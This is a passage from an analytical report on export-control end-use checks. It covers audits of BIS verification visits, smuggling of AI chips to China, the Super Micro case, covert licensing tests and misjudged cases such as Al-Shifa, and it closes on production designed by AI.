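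A few hundred visits could still be valuable if specialists chose them well. But the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General interviewed eight specialists and found that they had no common method. One looked at shipments 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years, by which time an item may have changed hands for innocent reasons. None had carried out a risk assessment. Most did not mention using the bureau's targeting guidelines, and one was unfamiliar with them. They searched millions of shipping records largely by hand and did not record why they chose one shipment over another, so nobody can tell afterwards whether they could have chosen better.

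### Checks on goods that might reach Russia

The first of the two audits covered fiscal 2022 and 2023. BIS's case system held 2,988 checks for those years, 676 of them identified as mainly about Russia or Belarus. BIS refuses licences for high-risk goods to either country, so the specialists concentrated on goods that might reach Russia or Belarus through a third country.

| Rating | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 | Both years |
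|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 143 | 401 | 544 |
| Unfavourable | 2 | 36 | 38 |
| Unverified | 29 | 65 | 94 |
| All checks | 174 | 502 | 676 |

BIS told the inspector general that almost 20 per cent of these checks were not favourable, and that this showed the checks worked. The exact figure was 132 of 676, or 19.5 per cent. However, only 38 of the 132, or 5.6 per cent of all checks, found signs of a breach. Officers could not complete the other 94. An incomplete check is still useful, because an honest company can usually be found at its own address, but it doesn't show where the goods went. Specialists also pick shipments that look risky, so neither percentage is an estimate of how much trade is diverted.

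The inspector general's staff reviewed 157 files, covering all 132 unfavourable and unverified checks and 25 favourable ones that the staff chose by judgement. In 111 files, or 71 per cent, the system lacked shipping papers or evidence from the visit. The specialists later produced further documents for 79 of them. For seven, they could find no documents, not even the officer's trip report. Most of the files came from unfavourable or unverified checks, so the 71 per cent figure does not represent all 676 checks.

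The gaps matter because the supervisor who decides the rating normally wasn't at the site. Specialists sometimes left out photographs, emails and shipping papers when they sent a case up for a decision, so the supervisor had only the trip summary. Without a photograph or a list of serial numbers, a supervisor may not be able to tell whether the officer saw the pumps or only heard about them from the manager.

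Follow-up was also poor. Seven of the 38 unfavourable checks had no investigative lead. Of the 94 unverified checks, only 26 led to a prompt entry on the watch list. Another 53 led to an entry at least 60 days late, in one case 706 days late. The remaining 15 led to no entry. Specialists added 19 of the parties only after the inspector general's staff asked about them. One company had ignored a request for a visit and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the recipient of the goods was supposed to be. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it. Supervisors blamed staff turnover.

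BIS accepted four of the six recommendations, including written procedures, central records and training. It refused to commission a cost study of automated tools because it was already working on such tools, and the inspector general treated that recommendation as met. The two still disagree over the number of checks. The inspector general had made similar criticisms in 2020, and BIS responded with guides that explained how to enter data but not how to choose which shipments to check.

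### Checks in China that nobody closed

The second audit covered all 642 checks that BIS had approved for China and Hong Kong. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General examined whether BIS had completed them on time and acted on the results, but not how specialists had selected them.

Ninety-nine checks were still open months or years later. For 23 of them, involving goods worth about $1.75 million, nobody had made the visit. BIS therefore completed at most 619 checks, which lowers the rate to about one export in 15,100. For most of the other 76, an officer had made the visit but the specialist had not rated the result and sent it to a supervisor. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. Because of these delays, 13 sets of parties with bad results were missing from the watch list, and specialists had not opened five leads they should have. BIS's system cannot send reminders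 about overdue checks, and managers learned of the overdue checks only from the audit.

BIS agreed with both recommendations, which were to monitor each check until it is closed and to report progress to a senior official. It disputed the finding that it had not done enough to enforce controls on China, arguing that checks are only one part of enforcement. It also blamed the previous administration for weaknesses. The inspector general answered that checks are BIS's main way of verifying that people use exports as intended.

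Both audits are good evidence of how BIS manages its checks, but they only weakly support conclusions about whether its ratings are right. The inspector general's staff compared ratings with documents and did not go back to companies with favourable ratings to see what was happening there.

### Why checks fail

The State Department licenses exports of military goods and checks their recipients through a programme called Blue Lantern. *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, summarises the department's annual report for fiscal 2025. The department started checks on more than 390 licences or applications in 82 countries and closed more than 350 cases. Of the closed cases, 27 per cent were unfavourable, down from more than a third the year before.

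The causes are more informative than the rate. The last column of the table is an interpretation of the department's categories.

| Leading cause of an unfavourable result | Cases, 2024 | Cases, 2025 | What remained in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to cooperate | 32 | 55 | Possibly everything |
| Derogatory information or unreliable party | 27 | 29 | Who the recipient really is |
| Order or receipt of goods not confirmed | 10 | 20 | Whether the item arrived |
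| Existence of the party not confirmed | 1 | 9 | Whether there is a recipient |
| No secure storage | 11 | 5 | Whether the item is safe |

The 2025 figures add up to 118, but 27 per cent of about 350 cases is about 95, so some cases must have had more than one cause. Cooperation, identity or receipt account for 113 of the 118, and storage accounts for the other five. No category covers cases in which an officer found the item being used for the wrong purpose.

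Such cases may exist, because these are only the leading causes, and "derogatory information" could include reports of past misuse. A recipient who has diverted goods also has a strong reason to refuse a visit, so some refusals probably hide misuse. Even so, most of these checks failed before an officer could observe any use. Officers did not necessarily observe use in the other 73 per cent either. An officer has little reason to give an unfavourable rating to a company that exists, answers questions and has the goods in a locked store, even if the company later misuses them.

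BIS would count several of these causes as unverified. Blue Lantern's 27 per cent is therefore more comparable to the 19.5 per cent of BIS checks that weren't favourable than to the 5.6 per cent with signs of a breach.

### A programme that does not check use

The Defense Department has acknowledged this limit in its own monitoring. Its Golden Sentry programme covers arms and equipment that the American government itself supplies to other governments. Federal law requires monitoring that gives reasonable assurance, as far as practicable, that recipients use them for their intended purposes. The programme verifies that recipients still have the equipment and guard it properly, but defence officials said in interviews for GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022) that it is not designed to verify how they use it.

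The Defense Department had given Guatemala's government Jeeps, and between 2018 and 2021 there were several allegations that they had been used outside their intended operations. In one case, the department concluded that they had been used to intimidate American embassy officials. An inventory would not have detected this misuse, because the government still had the Jeeps. Department officials said they relied mainly on outsiders to report misuse, yet they had not considered looking into the outside reports that GAO found. GAO recommended evaluating whether the programme gives any assurance about how equipment is used. In December 2025, the department was still arranging a study.

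A visitor can sometimes notice misuse anyway. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) describes an official who saw markings on American vehicles suggesting that the recipient had passed them to an unauthorised unit. Another official checked the seals on missile containers and, if one was broken, examined the missile for tampering. Officials first learned of 12 other incidents from news reports or social media.

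The State Department is supposed to investigate such reports, but GAO found that it does so inconsistently. In February 2025, the Defense Department's list of possible violations contained 158 incidents:

- 53 were open, and 23 of these had reached the State Department more than three years earlier.
- 105 were closed, but 43 of these had no findings on record and another 30 had no clear ones. That leaves 32 closed cases with a clear answer.

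One closed case concerned an anti-tank missile that an adversary had obtained. The list gave the missile's serial number, but the official responsible told GAO he had not investigated. GAO also examined 12 incidents, which it chose for variety rather than as a representative sample. The State Department could document findings or actions for only two. While the 12 incidents were under investigation, American officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved.

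Since 2019 the State Department has reported three violations to Congress. It could not show that it had decided whether most of the other cases met the legal test for a report. The department accepted GAO's recommendations, which included guidance on what to report and how to investigate. Until it follows them, the small number of confirmed violations is weak evidence of how many recipients misuse what they get.

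### Checking AI chips from a distance

Some goods are too numerous to check by visit but can transmit data about themselves. AI chips are the main example, and governments have a strong reason to want this data. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, partly through universities and shipments via South-East Asia. According to BIS, American prosecutors in March 2026 accused three people of conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through South-East Asian front companies.

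The simplest remote check is a tracking device in the box. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that American authorities had secretly put trackers in shipments they thought likely to be diverted to China. A tracker follows a shipment only until someone finds the device or unpacks the goods.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar 2026) describes a way to check a chip's location after installation. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a question and times the reply, which the chip signs so that no other device can answer for it. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 2 milliseconds of sending the question, the signal has travelled at most 600 km there and back, so the chip is within 300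 km of the server. From Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, a reply would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer without stealing its signing key.

Real networks are slower than light, so a chip at its declared location may appear farther away than it is. The method also gives little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip that never responds could be in China or in a crate in Johor. Avellar therefore suggests using the timing test first and following up anomalies with a video tour or a visit. A video tour is cheaper than a visit, but the host can stage it or generate it with AI.

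These methods show where a chip is but not who controls it, so Avellar proposes that exporters search company filings for hidden owners before a sale. To check how the chips will be used, exporters would also compare the customer's declaration with public records of its business. That should catch a property company that orders thousands of AI chips for no obvious reason, but it would not catch a real data-centre company that provides cloud hosting, as declared, to a tenant who trains models for an army.

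Monitoring the chips' workload might reveal more about their actual use. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while answering users' questions produces demand that rises and falls over the day. A record of power draw and network traffic could help to distinguish the two, but it would not show what the trained model was for. Training a model for drug discovery could produce the same pattern as training one for weapons design.

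Monitoring may also reduce sales. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that foreign buyers who dislike American oversight inside their hardware may turn to suppliers in Europe or Israel. This objection is probably stronger for workload monitoring than for a location test, because workload monitoring reveals more about use and gives legitimate customers more reason to fear for their trade secrets.

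Location helps even less with chipmaking machines, which are large, expensive and seldom smuggled. Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, cites reports that Chinese factories legally imported such machines to make older types of chip and then used them to make advanced ones, which the rules forbid. Here the recipient exists and the machine is where it should be, so only evidence of what the factory makes can reveal the breach.

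### Private auditors and who pays them

Grunewald proposes letting private firms do the visits. Importers of certain goods would have to hire a BIS-accredited auditor, which would make random inspections under a BIS-approved plan and report suspected violations. At a data centre, the auditor would count the servers and examine a few closely. BIS could penalise an auditor that failed to carry out the plan.

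Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if auditors visit large sites more often. That is 840 inspections a year, compared with BIS's 1,840 checks on goods of every kind. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005 per cent of the chips' price.

If the auditors draw sites afresh each month, the estimate implies a monthly detection chance *p* for any one chip, where

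1 − (1 − *p*)⁶ = 0.95, so *p* ≈ 0.39.

Each month there would be a chance *p* of about 39 per cent that an auditor visited the right site and noticed that the chip was gone. The scheme depends heavily on how thoroughly auditors check, because if they noticed only half as often, *p* would fall to about 0.20 and the six-month figure to about 73 per cent.

An auditor chosen and paid by the importer has a reason not to look very hard. Grunewald's estimate works out to about $50,000 per chip and $3,000 per inspection. A thousand diverted chips would be worth $50 million, so a smuggler could easily afford to reward an auditor for being careless.

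An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how serious this problem can be. Large polluting plants there had to hire private firms to measure their emissions three times a year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions over two years. Under the existing system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Some audits cost less than taking all the measurements would have, which suggests that the auditors skipped some.

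The researchers randomly assigned half of the plants in each region to new rules. These plants had to use a randomly assigned auditor, whom a central fund paid a fixed fee. An independent team made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. False passes fell by 80 per cent, and the plants began to pollute less. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad firms with good ones. The experiment tested the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

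Chip audits differ from pollution tests, but Gujarat's old system already had the main safeguards in Grunewald's proposal. The state certified its auditors and could decertify them for inaccurate reports. Having BIS assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on importers would remove the proposal's most obvious conflict of interest.

Repeat visits would be harder to apply to some kinds of audit than to others. A second team can count the servers a week later and expose an auditor who invented the first count. If the first auditor reported what the servers were computing, the second team would need a trustworthy record of that work to check the report, because the servers would be computing something else by then.

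## How often end-use inference fails

The researchers in Gujarat could measure how often pollution auditors were wrong because a second team repeated a random share of the readings. No government seems to have published a similar measurement for judgements about end use. Officials rate, refuse and prosecute buyers in large numbers, but nobody later checks a random sample of approved buyers to see how many lied. We know about failures mostly from outcomes, such as an American chip found in the wreckage of a Russian missile, or an accusation that later proved unfounded.

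### Why the failure rate is unknown

BIS gave an unfavourable rating to 5.6 per cent of its checks on goods that might reach Russia. This is not the share of recipients who divert goods, and it is not BIS's error rate either. Let *d* be the share of checked recipients who really divert goods, *s* the chance that a check exposes a diverter, and *f* the chance that an honest recipient gets an unfavourable rating. Then

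unfavourable share = *d* × *s* + (1 − *d*) × *f*

One known number cannot fix three unknown ones. The table gives three invented sets of values that all produce 5.6 per cent.

| Diverters (*d*) | Chance of exposing one (*s*) | Honest recipients rated badly (*f*) | What the errors would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 5.05% | About nine in ten unfavourable ratings fall on honest recipients |
| 5.6% | 100% | 0% | None |
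| 25% | 20% | 0.8% | Four in five diverters escape |

Nobody can tell from BIS's ratings alone which row is closest to the truth. The unfavourable share also depends on how specialists pick which recipients to check, so better targeting would raise it even if smugglers behaved the same.

An export approved by mistake looks the same in the files as one approved correctly. The mistake comes to light only through some later event, such as Hussein Kamel's defection from Iraq or the crash of a drone with its circuit boards intact. False alarms in licensing are probably even harder to discover, because a fertiliser company that was refused pumps cannot prove what it would have done with them.

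Agencies publish counts of their own activity instead. For 2025, BIS reports 162 indictments, up from 112 the year before. In fiscal 2025 it also issued 455 warning letters, detained 705 shipments and seized 232. The rise in indictments could reflect better detective work or more smuggling. Some of the cases have little to do with judging end use. The list of criminal convictions, for example, includes a man who filed false papers for a ring that smuggled stolen vehicles.

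### Foreign parts in Russian weapons

Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, examines Russian weapons and lists their foreign parts on a public website, War & Sanctions. By early August 2026 it had identified 5,816 foreign-made parts in 202 weapons systems, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine claims it found over 5,000 foreign-made components* (2026). On 2 March the site listed 5,534 parts in 190 systems (DroneXL, 2026). Both counts average about 29 parts per system, so the total seems to have grown mainly because investigators examined more kinds of weapon. The increase is weak evidence of whether Russia was importing more.

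The website counts kinds of part, and a single kind may be in thousands of weapons. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, reported that the missiles and drones from one set of October strikes contained 100,000 individual foreign parts. Most of the listed parts come from the United States and China, according to DW, and 137 are listed as made in Germany. In one Russian missile, 62 of the 140 foreign parts were American, according to Euromaidan Press. HUR also tracks factory equipment, and has counted 1,454 foreign machines and other items at 181 Russian defence firms, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Exposes Foreign Tech Sustaining Russia’s War Machine*.

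A foreign part in a missile proves that the part reached a weapons maker, but not that it got past the controls introduced after the invasion of February 2022, because Russia could have bought it earlier and stored it. A production date after the invasion rules that out. Militarnyi's *Russia Replaces Dutch Components in Shaheds with Chinese and Taiwanese Ones* quotes Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, as saying that investigators had found American and European parts from 2025 in Russian drones.

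Investigators cannot tell from the wreckage in Ukraine how many purchases the controls stopped, because they see only the missiles Russia managed to build. They would find foreign chips whether controls had blocked 5 per cent of Russia's orders or 95 per cent.

Not every part reflects an official's misjudgement of its purpose, either. A transistor that works in a drone may work equally well in a washing machine, so its design gives almost no clue to its end use, and its maker may have sold it to an honest distributor who needed no licence. Evidence of diversion was often in the trade figures. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia’s War in Ukraine* (2024) describes large increases in four American chipmakers' exports to countries whose companies were known to reship goods to Russia. A single order would not have revealed this pattern, just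 as a single workshop in the Khan network could not have recognised a centrifuge programme.

Serial numbers could make some of this wreckage usable for a proper study of misses. In July 2026 Ukraine gave partner countries hundreds of serial numbers from parts in Russian missiles and drones, according to the President of Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Provided Partner Countries with Hundreds of Serial Numbers* (2026). A manufacturer can often use a serial number to find the first buyer, and investigators can then follow the resales. If governments did this for a random sample of parts and published the results, we would know how often somebody ignored a red flag in the paperwork, though only for purchases that succeeded.

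### How many AI chips reached China

AI chips are few and expensive enough for researchers to try to estimate how many are smuggled. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a 90 per cent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's AI computing power. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, a practice the rules generally allowed at the time.

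Epoch AI, a research group, reached this figure by taking a weighted blend of two estimates. For the first, it started from indictments and press investigations, which together allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this number for allegations that might be false and raised it for undiscovered smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell, assuming between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024 with between 204 and 12,000 chips each. The second estimate had a median of 700,000.

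The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. If 100,000 smuggled chips are known, the total is 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent but a million at 10 per cent. Epoch AI considered that whole range and used a median of 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Because the estimate assumes a detection rate, it cannot be used to work out how often controls miss smuggled chips.

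The allegations are also concentrated in two cases. The Super Micro case accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, for about 111,000, which is 89 per cent of the total between them. The suspicion about Megaspeed rests on something very like a material balance:

136,000 chips imported = 86,000 at its sites + 50,000 unexplained

As with Iraq's growth media, the gap doesn't show where the missing chips went, so the model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

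Other estimates are similar but not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. ChinaTalk, a newsletter, projected that figure forward to 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI also took much of its grey-market method from CNAS, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates would be.

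Customs records offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion gap, but customs offices also classify goods and record their origin differently, which may explain part of it. C4ADS counted only documented shipments and found far less. It identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, which it considers almost certainly an underestimate.

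### The Super Micro case

The largest allegation, the conspiracy to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, is still before the courts. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw had pleaded not guilty in April, as Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reported. Chang had not appeared in court by October, and Super Micro is not a defendant, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). On 8 December prosecutors added a defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao,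 and alleged that the conspirators diverted technology on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The charges against Liaw, Chang and Shao remain allegations.

The Megaspeed allegation may also affect the smuggling estimates. Epoch AI had treated Megaspeed and the unnamed buyer in the Super Micro case as separate companies with separate chips. If the two schemes overlapped, the list of allegations may count some chips twice.

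Prosecutors say a company in South-East Asia could not have stored or used all the servers it was ordering, so the quantity did not fit the declared purpose. Licensing officers look for this kind of mismatch, yet prosecutors say $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025 alone. BIS nevertheless states in its report for that fiscal year that export controls ensured sensitive goods "were not diverted to parties of concern".

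In the other failure, according to the indictment, Sun helped set out dummy servers for an inspection in December 2025 and made false statements to a Commerce Department officer. The real servers had already gone to China. Constantin adds that the group allegedly used a hair dryer to attach serial numbers. If so, even counting boxes and reading labels, the easiest kind of check to do well, may not establish that the goods are there. It is unclear whether the officer believed Sun. The Justice Department has released surveillance pictures of people preparing the dummies, but the pictures don't show when investigators learned of the deception.

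### Covert purchasing tests

A covert test avoids the main obstacle to measuring misses, because the tester knows that the buyer is lying. In a test GAO reported in 2009, its investigators set up a front company with fictitious staff and bought sensitive dual-use and military items from American manufacturers and distributors. They then mailed dummy versions of some items to a country known as a transit point for smuggled technology, and nobody stopped the parcels.

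The result shows that a determined buyer could get such goods out of the country, but it is little evidence of how licensing officers perform. The investigators bought the goods inside the United States, where sellers had few legal duties to ask about purpose, and never applied for an export licence. GAO also chose the items itself and made only a few purchases, so a success rate based on them would mean little.

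GAO has tested licensing more directly in another field, the domestic control of radioactive materials. In 2007 it applied for licences in the names of two invented companies. The federal regulator issued one within about a month without visiting the company. A state regulator said it would visit, and GAO withdrew that application. In a second round, reported in 2016, GAO applied to three regulators. Two refused, and the third granted a licence after accepting assurances about what the company would do later. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that an invented company can pass a paper review much more easily than an in-person check.

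These tests measure only misses. To measure false alarms, testers would have to submit honest orders with odd features, such as a real fertiliser works' order for an unusual number of spare pumps, and count how many of them officials refused. No agency seems to have run such a test. An agency tested only for misses could improve its score just by refusing more orders.

### The factory in Khartoum

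On 20 August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. Al-Qaeda had bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania 13 days earlier. Clinton administration officials said that the factory was involved in making the nerve agent VX and had links to Osama bin Laden. The attack killed a night watchman. Critics have guessed that far more people died because Sudan lost a major source of medicines, but nobody has measured this reliably.

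The main physical evidence was a soil sample that a CIA agent had collected near the factory. A laboratory reported that it contained EMPTA, a chemical that can be used to make VX, and officials said that EMPTA had no commercial use. Outside chemists questioned both claims, arguing that EMPTA might have legitimate uses and that a laboratory could mistake pesticide residue for it. A chemist hired by the owner's lawyers later found no trace of EMPTA in samples from the ruins.

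Even a correct laboratory result would have shown only that the chemical had been in that soil, not who had put it there or what the factory made. The strength of this evidence also depends on how many sites the CIA had sampled. If agents test 200 harmless sites with a method that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, they should expect two false positives.

Officials knew little about the factory's declared business. They said at first that it sold no medicines, but it made them for people and animals, and a UN committee had approved a contract for it to supply veterinary medicine to Iraq. The factory had been sold a few months before the attack, and officials did not know who owned it when they attacked. Someone who knew the Sudanese drug trade could have corrected much of this, just as a specialist in animal feed might have helped the inspectors who wrongly cleared Al Hakam in 1994.

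The dispute remains unresolved. The United States opposed Sudan's request for a UN investigation. It froze the owner's assets after the attack and released them in 1999 when he sued. An appeals court dismissed a separate claim for compensation in 2010 without deciding what the factory had made. Several of Clinton's senior officials continued to defend the attack, but the 9/11 Commission noted in 2004 that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment. That assessment was probably wrong, though destroying the factory removed much of the evidence that could have settled the question.

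### Two trailers near Mosul

In April and May 2003, Kurdish and American forces in northern Iraq found two trailers fitted with tanks, pipes and compressors. On 28 May the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency published a paper calling the trailers mobile plants for making biological weapons agents and the strongest evidence so far that Iraq had been hiding a biological weapons programme.

Iraqi staff said the equipment made hydrogen for weather balloons, which artillery units use to measure the wind. The two agencies accepted that it could make hydrogen but thought it was inefficient and larger than necessary for that purpose. They suggested that the hydrogen explanation was a cover story. Analysts had dismissed the rocket explanation for Iraq's aluminium tubes in a similar way.

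The agencies relied heavily on an informant, later known as Curveball, who had described mobile weapons plants to German intelligence before the war. The trailers resembled his description, which seemed to confirm both his account and their purpose. But a rough description of tanks and pumps on a trailer fits many kinds of equipment, so the resemblance was weak evidence. In 2011 the informant admitted inventing the story.

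The Iraq Survey Group examined the trailers and concluded in 2004 that they were almost certainly built only to generate hydrogen. It judged them impractical for making biological agents. Unlike Al-Shifa, the trailers survived for other experts to inspect, and little serious doubt remains about their purpose.

People still disagree about what officials knew. The Washington Post reported in 2006 that a team of American and British technical experts examined the trailers in Iraq, unanimously rejected the weapons explanation, and sent its findings to Washington on 27 May 2003, a day before the agencies published their paper. Two military teams had earlier reached the opposite conclusion. Defence intelligence officials denied ignoring the experts and said later work took their findings into account. Either way, teams with full access to the equipment disagreed for weeks about its purpose, and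 the public first heard the wrong answer.

### What a low base rate does to a good test

Al-Shifa and the trailers became famous because of what governments said and did about them. Ordinary screening can produce far more false alarms without attracting notice. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the 9.35 million American exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2020 to 2024 was harmful, and that a test catches 90 per cent of harmful exports and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. All three rates are invented, and the test is probably much better than any real one.

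- There are 935 harmful exports, of which the test catches about 840 and misses about 95.
- There are 9,349,065 harmless exports, of which the test wrongly flags about 93,500.
- The test therefore flags about 94,300 exports, of which 840, or 0.9 per cent, are harmful.

An officer who investigated every flag would find about 111 harmless exports for each harmful one. The test would produce nearly 19,000 flags a year, roughly ten times the number of end-use checks that BIS completes worldwide. If harmful exports were more common, a much larger share of the same test's flags would be correct.

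| Harmful exports | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 840 | 93,500 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,400 | 93,400 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 84,200 | 92,600 | 48% |

Officials can therefore gain a lot by narrowing the pool before they test it. A tip about a particular front company may raise the base rate a hundredfold, and no realistic improvement in the test would help as much. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.009 per cent for half the flags to be correct.

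They can also apply a second test to the exports the first one flagged. If it has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, about 760 harmful and 935 harmless exports remain flagged, so 45 per cent of the flags are now correct. But misses rise from about 95 to about 180, because both tests must now flag a harmful export for it to be stopped. Real tests would do worse, because one good set of false papers may get a harmful export past both tests, and an honest buyer with an unusual business may look suspicious in both.

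### The case for imperfect controls

Defenders of export controls can accept all of this and still argue that the controls are worth keeping, because even controls that miss some purchases delay weapons programmes, raise their costs and deter some suppliers.

Even controls that rarely block a purchase can delay a product with many parts. Suppose that a missile needs 140 different foreign parts, like the one that Ukrainian investigators examined, and that controls have a 1 per cent chance of blocking each purchase. If the purchases are independent, the chance that all 140 succeed at the first attempt is 0.99¹⁴⁰, or about 24 per cent. Controls that miss 99 orders in 100 would still delay the missile about three times out of four. The makers can order again, keep spares or redesign the circuit, so they may still complete the missile, but later.

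Russia's imports fit this pattern. Controls at first hampered its purchases of the goods it most needed on the battlefield, but by the end of 2023 those imports had largely returned to pre-war levels. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations cites this finding from the KSE Institute, a research centre in Kyiv, and concludes that the controls have been ineffective. The same figures could support a more favourable conclusion, since they imply that Russia was short of important parts for part of the first two years of the war. The subcommittee's Democratic staff had little reason to emphasize this, because they wrote the report to argue for stricter enforcement and a larger budget for BIS.

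Smugglers' prices give a rough measure of how much export controls raise the cost of chips for Chinese buyers. In one case that Epoch AI lists, chips with a manufacturer's price of about $50 million were worth $103 million on resale, and in another the price rose from $180 million to $230 million. Smuggled chips may typically cost one and a half to two times the original price, so a Chinese company gets between half and two-thirds as many chips for its money. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling still grew, from about 169,000 chips in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025.

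China has received only about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and the United States 72 per cent, according to Epoch AI. Export controls probably explain part of that gap, but American companies have also spent far more on data centres, and China has itself restricted imports of one Nvidia chip that the US government was willing to let it buy. Nobody can say how much of the gap the controls caused without a good estimate of what China would have bought if they hadn't existed.

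Evidence is mixed on whether substitute parts have made Russian missiles worse. An official quoted by UNITED24 Media said that an Iskander missile from 2025 contained fewer American and European parts than one from 2022, and more from Russia and Belarus. The official called the Russian chips poor but saw no clear effect on the missile's performance. Militarnyi later reported Vlasiuk's cautious view that the Iskander had become much less accurate. Both statements come from Ukraine, which is at war and wants its allies to keep sanctions in place. Chinese and Taiwanese parts have replaced the Dutch ones in Russia's Shahed drones, which suggests that some controls mainly changed the supplier.

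Deterrence is the hardest effect to measure, because a supplier's decision not to sell usually leaves no record. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s sanctions chief says foreign parts found in all Russian weapons* reports that Vlasiuk has cited documents in which a Chinese manufacturer told its Russian partners that sanctions prevented it from delivering certain goods. Such documents show that deterrence happens, but not how often. Researchers could learn more by comparing suppliers' sales before and after a well-publicised prosecution, although some of the lost sales would have moved to companies outside the study.

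The defence works best against programmes that need a steady supply of many different goods, such as a missile factory or a large data centre. A few blocked orders can hold up such a programme, and higher prices reduce what it can buy each year. The defence is much weaker when one purchase is enough to cause the harm, because a buyer can keep trying until somebody makes a mistake.

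## Why people may not understand production designed by AI

In nearly every case so far, somebody knew what the equipment was really for. An Iraqi engineer could explain why the aluminium tubes had such tight tolerances, Tahir knew where the centrifuge parts were going, and the managers of Al Hakam knew what its fermenters had made. Inspectors had to find these people, or evidence that contradicted them. If AI systems designed a plant, there may be no person who knows what its equipment is for.

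### From AI-designed parts to AI-designed plants

To tell whether AI systems made most of a plant's design decisions, an auditor needs a way to count decisions. In *The Platform*, Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about the long-term effects of AI, usefully divides the work into five overlapping stages: design, development (testing and refining prototypes), production, deployment, and adaptation (changing the system in light of experience).

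At each stage, the auditor can ask who chose among the alternatives and whether that person can explain the choice. An engineer who signs off an AI's floor plan without knowing why the AI chose it over the others has authorised a decision that the AI made. A plant that people designed can also become AI-designed after it opens. If AI systems choose every change for five years, the auditor may no longer learn much about the plant from the original drawings.

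| Kind of case | What AI systems decide | Where practice stands |
|---|---|---|
| AI-designed part | The shape of one component, to an engineer's specification | Working tools in some fields |
| AI-designed unit | Most of a working device, such as an amplifier | Research prototypes |
| AI-run process | What a plant or laboratory that people designed does next | Trials and some routine use |
| AI-designed plant | Most choices of process, equipment, layout and suppliers | No well-documented example |
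| AI-designed network | Also which plants trade with each other and how they change | Stories and forecasts |

AI contributes most to the design of small parts. *Alpha-RF* (2026) presents a tool for designing radio-frequency filters, which let some frequencies through a circuit and block others. The tool's designs matched or beat those of experienced engineers and took seconds instead of hours to produce. Researchers are also working on larger units. *K-TRAIL* (2026), a paper on generating radio-frequency circuits, cites conference papers on using AI to design whole amplifiers from end to end.

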